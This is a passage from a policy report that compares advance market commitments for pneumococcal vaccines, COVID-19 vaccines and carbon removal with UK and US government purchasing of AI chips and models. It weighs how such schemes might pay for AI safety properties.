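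Kremer, Levin and Snyder say they have no valid counterfactual, so nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the AMC, what they would have cost, or how much push funding donors would have provided. They still argue that the scheme was worthwhile, because vaccination at the pilot's initial prices cost about $83 per year of healthy life saved, and even a small chance of speeding it up would justify the money. This is a convincing reason to buy the vaccine but a weaker reason to buy it through an AMC, since the sponsors could have given Gavi the same $1.5 billion for ordinary purchases.

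### Gavi's evaluations

Gavi commissioned two evaluations of the pilot's results. The first, completed in 2015, compared the pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine and with the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* reports that coverage was three to four times higher than for either of the other two over a comparable period. The new vaccines also reached Gavi-supported countries only a year after rich ones. The evaluators would not attribute all of this to the AMC, because Gavi had other programmes to help countries introduce the vaccine and the World Health Organization had strongly recommended it before the AMC began.

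For the final evaluation, after the pilot ended in 2020, the evaluators interviewed 71 experts, reviewed more than 80 documents and compared the vaccine's uptake with that of the Hib, rotavirus and human papillomavirus vaccines. They concluded that the AMC had increased supply, especially up to about 2016, by making manufacturers more confident that they would have customers. They thought it had probably also raised coverage and so saved lives, though demand for the vaccine might have been high without it.

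The evaluators were more critical of how the scheme ran. There were significant shortages in the first three or four years. Gavi and UNICEF's demand forecasts were consistently too optimistic, which reduced manufacturers' trust in them. Price competition was also weak. The designers had expected a new manufacturer to enter much earlier than the Serum Institute did, and the evaluators thought the design of the subsidy had probably contributed too. According to Gavi's summary, almost everyone involved regarded the pilot as a success, but this is weak evidence of its effect because many of them had helped to fund, run or supply it.

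When Gavi announced the Serum Institute's lower price in June 2020, Aurelia Nguyen, speaking for the alliance, said the AMC had "achieved everything it set out to do" (Gavi, 2020). But one of the AMC's four stated objectives was to accelerate the development of vaccines suited to poor countries, and the evaluators found little evidence that it had.

### Research on new vaccines

Donald Light criticized the pilot as a purchase scheme that did nothing for research on new vaccines, and his criticism has held up fairly well. The final evaluators found no evidence that the AMC had sped up work on vaccines already in development. The Serum Institute's vaccine qualified before the fund closed, and Kremer, Levin and Snyder think the money UNICEF kept back may have helped. But the company also received push funding, so it is hard to say how much the AMC contributed.

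The AMC did more to improve the packaging of existing vaccines. Pfizer introduced a four-dose vial in 2016 and GSK did so in 2017, and the evaluators considered such vials essential for increasing supply and reducing the cost per dose. This innovation was useful, but one would expect it from a close target, because the firms already had a working vaccine and a large customer with clear needs.

A government might find it hard to choose a distant target even if it wanted one. Kremer, Levin and Snyder point out that a company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby for an AMC than one with an early idea. Politicians also like results before they leave office. The economists suggest launching several AMCs together, so that close targets provide early successes while work on the distant ones continues. The same pressures would probably affect an AMC for AI, because frontier labs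 have products almost ready for sale and much more political influence than a small group with a promising safety technique.

### Whether the sponsors paid too much

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigned for years for cheaper pneumococcal vaccines, objected that Pfizer and GSK received 82 per cent of the fund ($1.238 billion) for vaccines that were "at the brink of market entry" when the scheme began. MSF Access Campaign (2020) calculated that the two companies still charged Gavi about $9 to vaccinate each child, compared with $6 at the Serum Institute's price. Middle-income countries outside Gavi's programme could pay as much as $80.

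MSF Access Campaign also argued that the companies disclosed too little about their production costs and the cost of expanding their factories, so the designers lacked the information and expertise to negotiate a good price.

The cost of GSK's plant partly supports this complaint. The plant cost $411 million to build and could make 300 million doses a year, or about $1.40 for each dose of yearly capacity. GSK eventually promised Gavi 72 million doses a year, and at that rate the capacity to make them cost about $100 million. GSK's share of the subsidy was $540 million. GSK also had research and other costs to recover, so the $440 million difference is not a measure of its profit. But the need to build a factory cannot by itself explain a subsidy of that size.

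Kremer, Levin and Snyder reply that the sponsors needed to know the lowest price the firms would accept, which may be well above the cost of production. A firm might fear, for instance, that richer countries would demand discounts once they saw what Gavi paid. If the firms had refused, children would have gone without a vaccine whose benefits far exceeded any savings from a lower price, so it is better to risk offering too much when the sponsors can't tell what a firm will accept.

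The economists tested this by comparing the pilot's price of $3.50 with a price of $2.00. They assumed that the firms would certainly accept $3.50, and that the sponsors could spend any savings on other health programmes. Under these assumptions, the lower price is better only if the chance of refusal is below

f = 1.50h / (0.063 − 3.55h),

where h is the number of years of healthy life that a dollar would buy elsewhere. The numerator is the health that the sponsors could buy with the $1.50 saved on each dose. The denominator is the health they would lose if the firms refused: 0.063 years for each dose, minus what the $3.55 it would have cost them at the lower price could achieve elsewhere. (The $3.55 includes the average subsidy and delivery costs, less the country's copayment.)

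The economists say in the paper's main text that $3.50 is better if the lower price carries even a 4 per cent risk of refusal, but the figures in their appendix are different. There, a 1.5 per cent risk is enough if the alternative programme costs $1,638 for each year of healthy life, the threshold they refer to in the text. The required risk is even smaller with less effective alternatives, and rises to 25.4 per cent if the alternative costs $150 for each year of healthy life.

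The formula can also support the critics. If the sponsors could have used the savings as effectively as they used money on the pneumococcal vaccine, at about $83 per year of healthy life, the $2.00 price would be better unless the risk of refusal was above about 89 per cent. A refusal would do little harm, because the sponsors could spend the money on something almost as good. The case for a generous price is strong only if the product is much better than anything else the sponsor could buy.

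Kremer, Levin and Snyder concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both firms joined although one probably had much higher costs, and both kept supplying after prices fell. They also note that Gavi paid far less than other buyers. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose, and the US government $137. On balance, the sponsors probably overpaid, but in 2009 they had no reliable way to know by how much. A government negotiating with a frontier lab would have the same difficulty, and could reduce it by requiring the lab to open its accounts before they agree on a price.

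Similar reasoning suggests that the copayment of 20 cents a dose was too high. Even if the sponsors could have bought a year of healthy life elsewhere for $150, abolishing the copayment would have been worthwhile if it raised the number of vaccinated children by 4.76 per cent. The economists estimate that India's full participation would have raised it by 53 per cent, so a 9 per cent chance of persuading India to join would have been enough. The sponsors also had little need for a market test, since there was little doubt that the vaccines worked.

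### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020 the American government used advance purchase agreements to get COVID-19 vaccines under Operation Warp Speed, its programme to develop and produce them quickly. Kremer and colleagues note that the form of these agreements varied widely from firm to firm.

Pfizer's contract was close to pure pull funding. The government would owe the roughly $2 billion for its 100 million doses, or $20 a dose, only if regulators licensed the vaccine or authorised it for emergency use. If the trials had failed, Pfizer would have earned nothing from the contract and lost whatever it had already spent on producing doses. It did not have to worry about demand, because the government had agreed to the price and the whole quantity and would have to pay even if another company produced a better vaccine. Under the pneumococcal contracts, by contrast, Pfizer had a vaccine that was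 almost ready but a guarantee for less than 5 per cent of its doses.

Moderna, which was much smaller than Pfizer and had never brought a product to market, received both push and pull funding. The government helped pay for its clinical trials and other development work, and separately agreed to buy doses. Moderna did not have to return the development money if the vaccine failed, so taxpayers carried much of the scientific risk that Pfizer had kept. The order gave Moderna a customer to plan production around, but it still had to make and deliver the doses.

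A lack of buyers was probably not the main obstacle in either case. David Manheim, the Unjournal's third reviewer, argued that the real bottlenecks for COVID-19 vaccines were testing, approval and manufacturing. Every rich country wanted a vaccine, so a firm that produced one could expect to sell it. The contracts helped more by giving firms a reason to prepare for large-scale production before the trial results were known, which they might otherwise have delayed.

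In the same year, Gavi set up a fund for poorer countries as part of COVAX, an international scheme to finance COVID-19 vaccines. Gavi called the fund an AMC and offered manufacturers guaranteed volumes before regulators had licensed their vaccines. These guarantees went further than the small ones in the pneumococcal contracts.

Like Pfizer and Moderna, AI developers differ in how much financial risk they can take. A large frontier lab could, like Pfizer, fund its own research and wait for a purchase that depends on success. A small company working on a way to verify what AI chips are doing might need support like Moderna's, so a government that offered only a purchase commitment could attract mainly large labs.

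## What carbon removal purchase pledges have delivered

Carbon removal companies take carbon dioxide out of the air and store it. Some filter the air with machines, while others spread crushed rock that reacts with the gas or bury plant waste. Carbon removal resembles an AI safety property more than a vaccine does, because a vaccine protects the child who receives it, while a company that pays for a ton of removal gets the same climate as everyone who paid nothing. *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardly anyone buys removal unprompted and that most of the demand comes from companies that have voluntarily promised to reach net-zero emissions. The buyer also can't see or use a removed ton, so somebody has to measure it before the supplier can claim payment.

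The best-known purchase pledge is Frontier, a group of corporate buyers that launched in 2022 to buy $1 billion of carbon removal by 2030. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), the founders borrowed the idea from the pneumococcal pilot. They wanted to convince researchers, entrepreneurs and investors that there would be customers.

### How Frontier buys

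Frontier calls itself an AMC, but it chooses its suppliers and agrees a price with each, whereas Gavi offered the same terms to any manufacturer whose vaccine met the target profile. A firm that meets all of Frontier's criteria may still get nothing, so the $1 billion pledge gives no firm a claim on the money. In *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template*, Bebbington (2024) accepts that the pledge will have its intended effect only if Frontier's buyers turn it into signed contracts.

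*Apply*, Frontier's guide for suppliers, says a method should store carbon for more than 1,000 years and have a path to costing less than $100 a ton, removing more than half a billion tons a year, and being rigorously measured. Most of these conditions concern what a method might become, so Frontier has to judge the science, a job that pull funding is supposed to leave to firms. Frontier has assessed more than 500 companies so far.

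Early-stage firms can get a prepurchase of roughly $250,000 to $1.5 million, which Frontier pays before they remove any carbon. This is effectively push funding, since the buyers lose the money if the method fails. Firms that have tested their method in a small pilot can get an offtake agreement, usually for $10 million to $50 million, and receive the money only on delivery. Offtakes make up most of the spending, including $254 million of the $264 million that Frontier's buyers contracted in 2025.

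### A contract that binds the buyer more than the supplier

Before they finance a removal plant, lenders worry that the technology won't work, that the firm will build the plant badly, and that nobody will buy the output. Bebbington says Frontier wrote its contract to remove the last of these worries completely, provided the supplier sells all its output on the same terms. A typical project goes through five steps:

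1. The buyer and supplier sign a contract with a fixed price and volume, as early in the project as possible.
2. The supplier meets a list of conditions, such as getting a site permit and agreeing on a measurement protocol. If it can't, the buyer may leave.
3. Once the supplier has met the conditions, the buyer must pay for every credit that matches the contract's description. Most lenders and investors release their money at this point.
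4. The supplier builds the plant and shows that it works.
5. An outside organisation verifies the removal and issues credits, and the buyer pays.

After the third step, the buyer needs the supplier's consent to end the contract, except for a few listed reasons such as insolvency, a serious breach or failure to deliver a minimum quantity. This limit largely solves the hold-up problem.

The supplier's obligations are much weaker. If the supplier delivers too little, the buyer may leave the contract but can't claim damages, except for bad faith such as delivering invalid tons. The supplier doesn't have to put up collateral either. Bebbington argues that heavy penalties would scare off small firms trying something for the first time, and that late delivery does the buyer very little harm. In return for committing early, the buyer gets the first chance to buy the supplier's later output, which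 should be cheaper.

These terms make sense for a distant target, where many firms will fail through no fault of their own. But they also mean that the contracted tonnage is only the amount suppliers hope to deliver.

### Contracted and delivered tons

By October 2026, Frontier's buyers had signed contracts worth $679 million for 1,835,427 tons of carbon removal, according to Frontier's *Progress* dashboard. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 per cent of that amount.

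Many of the tons are not yet due, so that figure isn't a failure rate. Latitude Media described one deal in which Frontier agreed to pay $41 million for 116,000 tons from Arbor, a Californian company that turns waste wood into electricity and captures the carbon dioxide. Arbor isn't late, because its plant won't open until 2028, but its contract alone covers more tons than all of Frontier's suppliers have delivered so far. To judge the suppliers' performance, we would need to know how many tons were due by now, which the totals don't show.

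In a January letter to its buyers, Frontier (2026) reported that many companies had delivered late or fallen short of their contracts in 2025. Some had trouble keeping equipment working as they scaled up, some were waiting for underground storage to open, and others had removed carbon but were waiting for verification. Frontier had expected problems like these and says that some of its technologies will fail.

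Other suppliers will run out of money before they deliver. American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) reports that removal startups have begun to close without delivering any tons. Investors who backed the field between 2020 and 2022 were starting to expect a return, and new funding had become harder to raise, especially in rounds of $1 million to $5 million. An offtake doesn't pay a firm's wages while it develops its technology. When a supplier closes, Frontier keeps the money it had set aside for that offtake and can spend it elsewhere, so the buyers lose little money but don't get the removal.

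Deliveries are speeding up, and about 70 per cent of the tons delivered so far arrived after November 2025. In 2024 and 2025, Frontier's suppliers began building enough capacity to remove 2 million tons a year. At full output, those plants would remove all the tons Frontier has contracted in about eleven months, so most of their output must be meant for other customers. It is therefore hard to say how much of the construction Frontier caused. The strongest sign that it caused some is that it was the first offtake customer for five of the seven companies it signed offtakes with in 2025, though another buyer might have come forward later.

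Buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier have a higher delivery rate, partly because they buy easier products. Rink (2026), in *Durable CDR Market Update*, found that suppliers had delivered about 3 per cent of all the long-lasting removal ever contracted, but 13 per cent when he excluded those two buyers. Biochar, a charcoal made from plant waste that farmers mix into soil, made up about 80 per cent of the volume delivered in 2025. Frontier doesn't buy biochar because it judges that the method can't meet its criteria. Direct air capture, which uses machines to filter carbon dioxide from the air, has a much lower delivery rate. Buyers contracted almost 1.1 million tons of it in 2024 and 2025, according to Johnstone and colleagues, while suppliers received credits for about 1,800. A sponsor could easily raise its delivery rate by choosing targets that suppliers are already close to meeting,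 but it would do less for methods that still need development.

### Cost and measurement

Critics of early removal purchases point first to the price. Frontier has agreed to pay about $370 a ton on average, nearly four times the cost it hopes for at scale. The contracts it added after November 2025 average about $415, but the mix of methods also changed, so the increase doesn't prove that any one method became more expensive.

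The table compares average market prices with Frontier's estimates of what similar methods could cost at very large scale. Johnstone and colleagues base the average prices on a small number of public deals, and the categories match only roughly.

| Method | Price per ton, 2024 | Price per ton, 2025 | Frontier's estimate at scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct air capture | $315 | $593 | $200–$300 |
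| Crushed rock on farmland | $303 | $407 | $75–$200 |
| Bioenergy with carbon capture | $245 | $364 | $60–$200 |
| Adding alkaline material to water | $451 | $279 | $70–$200 |

Frontier argues in its defence that the first plants of any kind are expensive and that companies learn to cut costs by building them. That is reasonable, but the estimates of costs at scale are still forecasts. In January Frontier was increasingly confident that one promising method, which leaves ground rock in piles to absorb carbon dioxide, could cost less than $80 a ton. In June it estimated $80 to $120. Frontier's estimate for direct air capture is at least twice its $100 limit. Rink also doubts that prices are generally heading for $100.

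Measuring how much carbon has been removed is a harder problem. A company can weigh carbon dioxide before pumping it underground, but it has to use samples and models to estimate how much is removed by rock spread across thousands of fields or alkaline material dispersed in the sea. Johnstone and colleagues describe significant uncertainty about both removal methods, and note that there are still few independent assessments of how removal projects perform in practice.

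Frontier says that no outside registry or protocol for permanent carbon removal existed in 2022, and that suppliers have since made verified deliveries with every major method. It also expects suppliers to offer fewer tons for sale when the measurement is uncertain.

The contract needs a rule for changing how carbon removal is measured, because measurement methods will change as the science improves. If a better protocol shows that a ton of rock removes only half as much carbon as people thought, the supplier needs twice as much rock to earn the same money, since the price and number of credits in the contract stay the same. The supplier and its lenders would fear such changes if the buyer could impose them at will. Frontier's contract therefore requires both sides to agree, except that the buyer alone may approve a change proposed by the organisation that issues the credits. A government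 that buys an AI safety property will need a similar rule, because tests of AI systems also change quickly.

A market test can't solve this problem, because no customer would notice if a ton of carbon they paid to remove was never removed. Rink found that corporate buyers care about the reputation of the supplier and the registry. This gives them a reason to avoid embarrassing purchases, but a buyer who worries mainly about reputation wants credits that people believe are real, whether or not they are.

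### The market's dependence on Microsoft

Frontier is a small part of the market. By Rink's count, Microsoft had bought 78.5 per cent of the long-lasting removal that buyers had disclosed by April 2026. That month, Bloomberg's *Microsoft Staff Tell Carbon Removal Projects That Deals Paused* (2026) reported that the company was pausing purchases, and one source said the reasons were financial. Microsoft replied that its programme "has not ended", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It's Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026).

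By mid-July 2026, Microsoft had bought 8.55 million tons of removal credits of all kinds, about 80 per cent less than in the same period of 2025. The whole market had shrunk by 66 per cent, according to BloombergNEF figures reported in NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Cuts Purchases Of Carbon Removals By 80% Amid AI Push* (2026). These rounded numbers imply that all other buyers together bought roughly 10 million tons in each period, so their purchases changed little and did not make up for Microsoft's cut.

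Giana Amador, who runs the industry group Carbon Removal Alliance, told Axios that Microsoft's pause would not kill the industry (*Carbon removal leader say Microsoft pause isn't a death blow*, 2026). Microsoft has already contracted for tens of millions of tons that suppliers have yet to deliver, and she thinks the bigger problem is that most projects remove only thousands of tons a year. Rink adds that purchases by buyers other than Microsoft and Frontier grew by 151 per cent a year between 2021 and 2025. Johnstone and colleagues are less reassured, because even after that growth those buyers add little volume, and demand is probably too small to scale the technology.

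The pause also shows why a signed contract matters. At least three developers learned in April that Microsoft was shelving deals still under negotiation, according to Bloomberg's *How Microsoft Spooked the Global Carbon Removal Market* (2026). They may have spent money hoping for a sale, but they had no contract to enforce. Suppliers with signed agreements were in a much stronger position, although one developer heard that it should check its terms in case Microsoft tried to get out of the contract.

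### American government purchases

The US Department of Energy also tried to become a buyer, launching a $35 million prize in December 2022 for companies that would sell it removal credits. The department's *Funding Notice* names 24 semifinalists, who shared $1.2 million in May 2024. The department planned to choose up to ten of them, give each $375,000, and then pay each up to $3 million for verified removal.

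The U.S. Department of Energy was due to announce the ten winners of its carbon removal purchase prize on 7 May 2025. It missed that date, after many of the officials who oversaw carbon removal had left the department, as Trellis reported in *U.S. carbon removal industry in turmoil as federal support remains uncertain* (2025). Judging closed in December 2025, and the department's official page, *DAC Commercial CDR Purchase Pilot Prize*, still gives the status as "Continuation pending administration guidance". Only the winners can sell credits to the department, so it has not bought any removal through the prize.

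Congress continued to support the purchasing that the prize had begun, setting aside at least $45 million for it in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Carbon Capture Coalition's *FY26 Minibus Readout* (2026). President Trump signed the act, but semifinalists still had no customer. The House's bill for the following year would let the department move money away from several removal programmes, including the direct air capture prizes, according to Carbon180's *What the House FY2027 Energy and Water Development budget means for carbon*.

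Grants from the same department also proved uncertain. It considered cancelling two large direct air capture projects in October 2025 before deciding to keep them, according to Volcovici's *Le ministère américain de l'Énergie rétablit le financement des projets d'élimination*. By then each had received only $50 million of the $500 million or more that the previous administration had awarded. Still, a developer with a grant at least has the instalments already paid, while a supplier waiting to sell its first ton has received little for its work.

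A bill in Congress that has not yet passed would create a much larger and longer programme. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *CDR Leadership Act Summary* (2026) sets out purchases of 50,000 tons a year at first, at no more than $750 a ton, rising to 10 million tons a year from 2036. The price limit would fall to $150 a ton from 2037. At the maximum prices, yearly spending would grow from $37.5 million to $1.5 billion by 2031. With a schedule like this, firms would know how far they need to cut their prices and by when.

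### Demand after the fund ends

In June 2026, Frontier's buyers committed another $915 million. They include Stripe, Shopify, Salesforce and H&M, as well as Google and Anthropic, which develop frontier AI models. Frontier puts its total commitment at $1.8 billion, which implies a first round of roughly $900 million, less than the $1 billion it usually cites.

The new money comes with different terms. Frontier plans to make about 10 to 15 large purchases, through contracts of eight to ten years that can run until 2040. Each project must also have what Frontier calls a "clear line of sight" to lasting demand, meaning a credible account of how public policy will cover the cost of the removal by the time the contract expires. Frontier will therefore favour places that have passed such policies or probably will. The policy might be a carbon market that requires companies to remove whatever they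 still emit, or an industrial rule that builds removal into an existing process, such as treating wastewater with limestone. A government could also pay for removal directly, through purchases or tax subsidies.

This condition is in effect an admission that a purchase pledge can't sustain the market alone. Vaccine manufacturers could keep selling to Gavi after the pilot's subsidy ran out, but carbon removal has no such customer. Even if its price fell from $370 to $80 a ton, a company with no climate target would still have no reason to buy it. Frontier estimates that public policy will have to create a few billion dollars of yearly demand by the mid-2030s and hundreds of billions by 2050, far more than its members could spend.

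The condition makes Frontier bet on politics as well as technology. Frontier counts nine jurisdictions that have passed laws to create demand for removal, including the European Union, Japan and the United States. But the American prize shows that such a law may be worth little to a supplier, and Rink doubts that policy will replace Microsoft's purchases in the next few years. A company with better technology may also find it harder to get a contract if its country has no suitable policy.

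Some suppliers reduce the risk by also selling something that customers have a private reason to keep paying for. Arbor plans to sell electricity and water, and farmers may want crushed rock because it can replace the lime they already spread on their fields.

The same distinction would matter for an AI safety property. If the property also made a model more reliable for its users, labs might keep providing it after the government's fund ran out. If it only protected other people, labs would have little commercial reason to do so, and the government would need to keep paying or make the property compulsory. Frontier relies on others to pass the rule its suppliers depend on, whereas a government could announce the rule together with the fund.

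## How governments already use purchases to steer AI companies

Britain has applied the advance market commitment (AMC) directly to AI, though for chips rather than models. In November 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, promised £100 million for inference chips, which run trained AI models. Her department would commit in advance to buying chips that met set performance standards. *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*, a press report, described this as a "first customer" promise modelled on the government's purchases of COVID-19 vaccines.

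At first the promise was not binding. The trade association techUK explained in *New package puts AI at the heart of national renewal package* that the government still had to carry out due diligence, because Britain had never made such a commitment before. Seven months later, the government raised the sum to £150 million in its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) and promised to award it that summer. It plans to spend a further £250 million on more specialised chips once the most promising technologies have matured.

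All of these chips will go into a £750 million supercomputer for the AI Research Resource, which gives British researchers, small firms and public bodies free computing time. The remaining £350 million will pay for hardware from established suppliers and for the data centre. The government is therefore buying chips for its own use, whereas Gavi's donors subsidised vaccines that other countries chose.

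### What kind of promise it is

The government defines an AMC in much the usual way, but its scheme isn't open to every supplier that meets the target profile. Firms compete for an award from the department, so a start-up could meet the performance standard and still not sell anything. Once the department has chosen its suppliers, the arrangement will look much more like an advance purchase agreement, as the American vaccine contracts did.

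The timetable also limits what the promise can achieve. Developing a chip can take years and cost millions before a company knows whether it works, according to *A decisive shift to power British AI*, the UK government press release that accompanied the plan. The government meant to choose its suppliers less than a year after the first announcement, and it wants the chips running by early 2028, so it can hardly be buying a chip that wasn't already well under way in 2025. With a target this close, the money is more likely to help a firm finish and manufacture a chip than to start research on a new one.

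The plan's main argument for the purchase is that it would give a chip start-up its first customer. A few large suppliers dominate the chip market, and a start-up without a credible early buyer may never get past a prototype. Running its chips in a national supercomputer would show other buyers that they work. The government expects much of the value to come from later sales to those buyers, including private data centres.

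That problem differs from hold-up because a chip start-up has many possible customers, but they don't yet trust its product. A fairly small purchase might be enough to persuade them if they take notice of it.

### Who can sell, and what the chips must do

The government first presented the scheme as one for British companies. techUK described the original £100 million as money for hardware made by British start-ups, and Kendall spoke of guaranteed payments to them. The June documents do not require suppliers to be British, though they describe British firms as "well placed to compete" and say the government hopes British designs will form a crucial part of the machine.

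An open competition would make the government more likely to get the best chip, but the money might then go abroad. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) has since proposed a middle course for public purchases of this kind, in which the government would judge firms by the building, hiring and investing they do in Britain, wherever they come from.

The published performance standard requires the hardware to outperform the current state of the art. The public documents give no figure for speed, cost or electricity use, so it is unclear how a chip that is better in one respect and worse in another would be judged. For example, if a new chip answers each user twice as fast as the best existing one but costs three times as much per answer, whether it meets the standard depends on how much the buyer values speed relative to cost.

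Better chips may also come out before delivery. If the department compares the start-up's chip with what was on sale when it signed the contract, it could end up in 2028 with hardware that is already out of date. If it compares the chip with the best available on delivery, the start-up could fail to meet the standard because a competitor has released something better, and it would presumably want a higher price for taking that risk.

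The chips don't have to pass the usual market test. Researchers will use the machine for free, which is weaker evidence of its value than a purchase would be. The department has some protection because it intends to operate the computing equipment it is buying and will notice if the equipment doesn't work.

### What the summer procurement produced

The award seems to have been delayed. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) updated its *Expression of Interest* (2026) on 29 July, it still described the AMC as "upcoming" and expected to award it that summer. The government doesn't appear to have announced a winner by early December.

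DSIT was also still looking for a site for the machine. It asked organisations to express interest by 10 August, and said the request was not yet a competition or a promise of funding. The first phase needs up to 10 megawatts of power by early 2028, and the full system needs 20 to 30 megawatts by the 2029–30 financial year.

Delays to the building could hurt a supplier as much as delays to its own chips. If the contract pays only once the hardware is working in the supercomputer, a start-up that delivers on time could wait months for its money because the power connection isn't ready. The contract could avoid this by paying after a test elsewhere, such as at the Scaling Inference Lab, which the government already supports and where companies can test new systems on realistic work. DSIT evidently expects some technical problems, because it has asked possible hosts how they would help to install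 novel hardware and fix faults.

### The sum compared with private investment

Kendall acknowledged in November 2025 that £100 million "sounds small" compared with American and Chinese spending. It is also small compared with what the leading British start-ups can raise. Fractile and Olix, which both develop inference chips, had raised more than £320 million between them by June 2026. Fractile raised £165 million of that in a round in May, according to City AM's *Fractile lands $220m as ministers hail ‘vote of confidence’ in UK AI*.

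Their later funding rounds were larger. Olix raised about £232 million in August at a valuation of £2.45 billion, according to UKTN's *UK chip firm OLIX valued at more than £2bn after major investment* (2026). In November, Fractile raised more than £500 million at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. Together, the two rounds total nearly five times the whole AMC.

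Revenue has two advantages over investment: the company doesn't have to give up a share of itself, and a sale to a demanding customer is better evidence that a chip works. The prospect of a government order may also have helped the companies to attract investors. But Fractile completed its November round without any announced order from the AMC, so it seems unlikely that a start-up of this kind would have failed without £150 million in public demand. The purchase could matter more to a company that is less popular with investors.

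The government's Sovereign AI fund has also bought shares in both Olix and Fractile, and the state-owned British Business Bank joined Fractile's funding round. If either company bids for the AMC, the government will be choosing between a firm it partly owns and that firm's competitors. It would gain both as an investor and politically from picking its own company. An independent committee like the one that assessed vaccines for Gavi would make the choice easier to trust.

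### Performance and security

The AMC is one of several schemes the government uses to support AI hardware and smaller AI companies. The table lists the main ones, with amounts as of December 2026.

| Scheme | Public money | Who can receive it | What it pays for |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Chip AMC | £150 million | Makers of hardware that beats the state of the art | Inference chips |
| Later chip purchase | £250 million | Not specified in the plan | More specialised chips |
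| AI hardware innovation | £120 million | Mainly UK-based companies | Research, prototypes and testing |
| Hardware security research | £18 million | Joint projects between government, industry and universities | Research and its commercial use |
| Hardware venture fund | Up to £150 million | UK-based hardware companies | Shares in the companies |
| Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme | Up to £180 million | UK-registered start-ups and small and medium-sized firms | AI for public bodies |

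The £18 million row is the most relevant to a government interested in safety. The plan warns that AI is exposing weaknesses in hardware, particularly in how chips protect their memory. It promotes CHERI, a British technology that builds protection into the processor and can eliminate whole classes of security flaw. Buyers may undervalue this protection because a break-in can also hurt people who never bought the chip.

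Yet the government supports hardware security mainly with research money, while it uses the promise of a purchase to reward performance. The plan does say that public buyers can set expectations for security. The AMC could have done this by requiring each chip to resist specified attacks as well as outperform its rivals. The tender may contain such a requirement, but the public description of the AMC includes only the one for performance.

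Under the chip AMC, the government buys hardware from companies that hope to supply frontier labs, and the Scaling Inference Lab is meant to show their products to those labs and other large customers. If the scheme succeeds, it will probably make advanced AI cheaper to run, which may be good for Britain. But it requires nothing of frontier labs, so it gives the government no say over how they train their models or what safeguards they add.

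### Buying AI from start-ups

The £100 million Sovereign AI R&D Procurement Scheme comes closer to paying for how an AI system behaves. The autumn 2026 Budget added £80 million to it. Companies develop a product for a particular public need, test it in real conditions and keep the intellectual property, so they can sell the product to others. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* limits the scheme to start-ups and small and medium-sized companies registered in Britain, which excludes the large frontier labs.

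One of the scheme's first four challenges is the safe use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The government wants a method that an organisation's head of information security could use to judge the risk of a specific agent in a specific setting. Companies can instead propose ways to reduce the risk through the agent's design, monitoring and controls. techUK reports that the scheme now also covers AI assurance, meaning outside checks on whether a system is trustworthy.

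This is the British scheme closest to a safety purchase. It could produce useful tools, but they would help organisations manage agents built by others. The government isn't offering to pay OpenAI or Google to make the underlying model safer. No government appears to have made an AMC for a safety property of a frontier model.

The first two contracts were for other challenges. On 2 December 2026 the government gave £3.1 million to Arondite, a defence company, for software that lets the armed forces change AI models without replacing the systems around them. Doubleword, an AI infrastructure company, received £2 million to run openly available models on British computers over 18 months. Doubleword aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output, according to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*.

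The two contracts add up to £5.1 million, less than 3 per cent of the scheme. The government planned to open another round on 7 December, but companies don't yet know which problems it will choose or how much it will pay to solve each one.

The contracts also mix push and pull funding. Both winners get a customer, but the scheme pays for products that are still at the demonstration stage and need further development. The government has chosen one company, Doubleword, to attempt the 50 per cent cost reduction. That target would also suit an AMC well. The government could offer any company a fixed payment for each unit of output it delivered at half the present cost, provided the quality stayed the same.

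Britain's Budget included £165 million for a programme on AI and biological risks, and techUK reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will add up to £200 million in model credits and access. Credits probably cost a lab less to provide than their stated value. Even so, a lab that offers its models on these terms clearly doesn't need a public purchase to make the work worthwhile. It may want influence, a good reputation or better knowledge of the risks, and a government might be able to bargain with those.

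### American contracts with frontier labs

American agencies buy directly from the frontier labs. In June and July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop AI for national security. The department can spend up to $200 million under each agreement, but it may spend far less. When it announced the OpenAI agreement, it had committed just under $2 million, about 1 per cent of the maximum.

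In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, arranged for civilian agencies to use OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for a nominal $1 and Google's for 47 cents. The labs clearly had motives other than revenue. They may have wanted civil servants to get used to their products, or hoped for larger contracts later.

At prices this low, the government can't easily steer a lab by threatening to withhold payment. Its leverage comes from access to its staff, data and future contracts, and from the signal a federal purchase sends to private customers. These are worth much more than $1, but a lab can't easily put a figure on them when deciding whether to spend money on a safety property.

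Labs sometimes adapt their products for an important public customer. In June 2025 Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies. These models refuse less often when handling classified material, and Anthropic kept them separate from the models it sells to everyone else. A lab can use a separate model to meet any condition that applies only to government use. The public then gets none of the condition's benefits, but is also protected if the condition weakens a safeguard.

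### The order on "unbiased" models

In July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an order that used federal purchasing to influence what language models say. Agencies were to buy only models that followed two principles. The first was that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, was that a developer must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

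To enforce this, the order required agencies to include compliance terms in new contracts. A vendor that broke the terms and didn't fix the problem could have to pay the cost of removing its model. But the order also told officials to allow for technical limits and avoid being too prescriptive. A vendor could comply by disclosing information such as its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) or its evaluation results.

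The White House budget office turned the order into guidance for agencies in December 2025. At a minimum, an agency should get the vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, help for users and a way for them to report bad answers. Frontier labs already published much of this for their ordinary customers, so they could probably meet the basic requirements with some paperwork and no change to a model.

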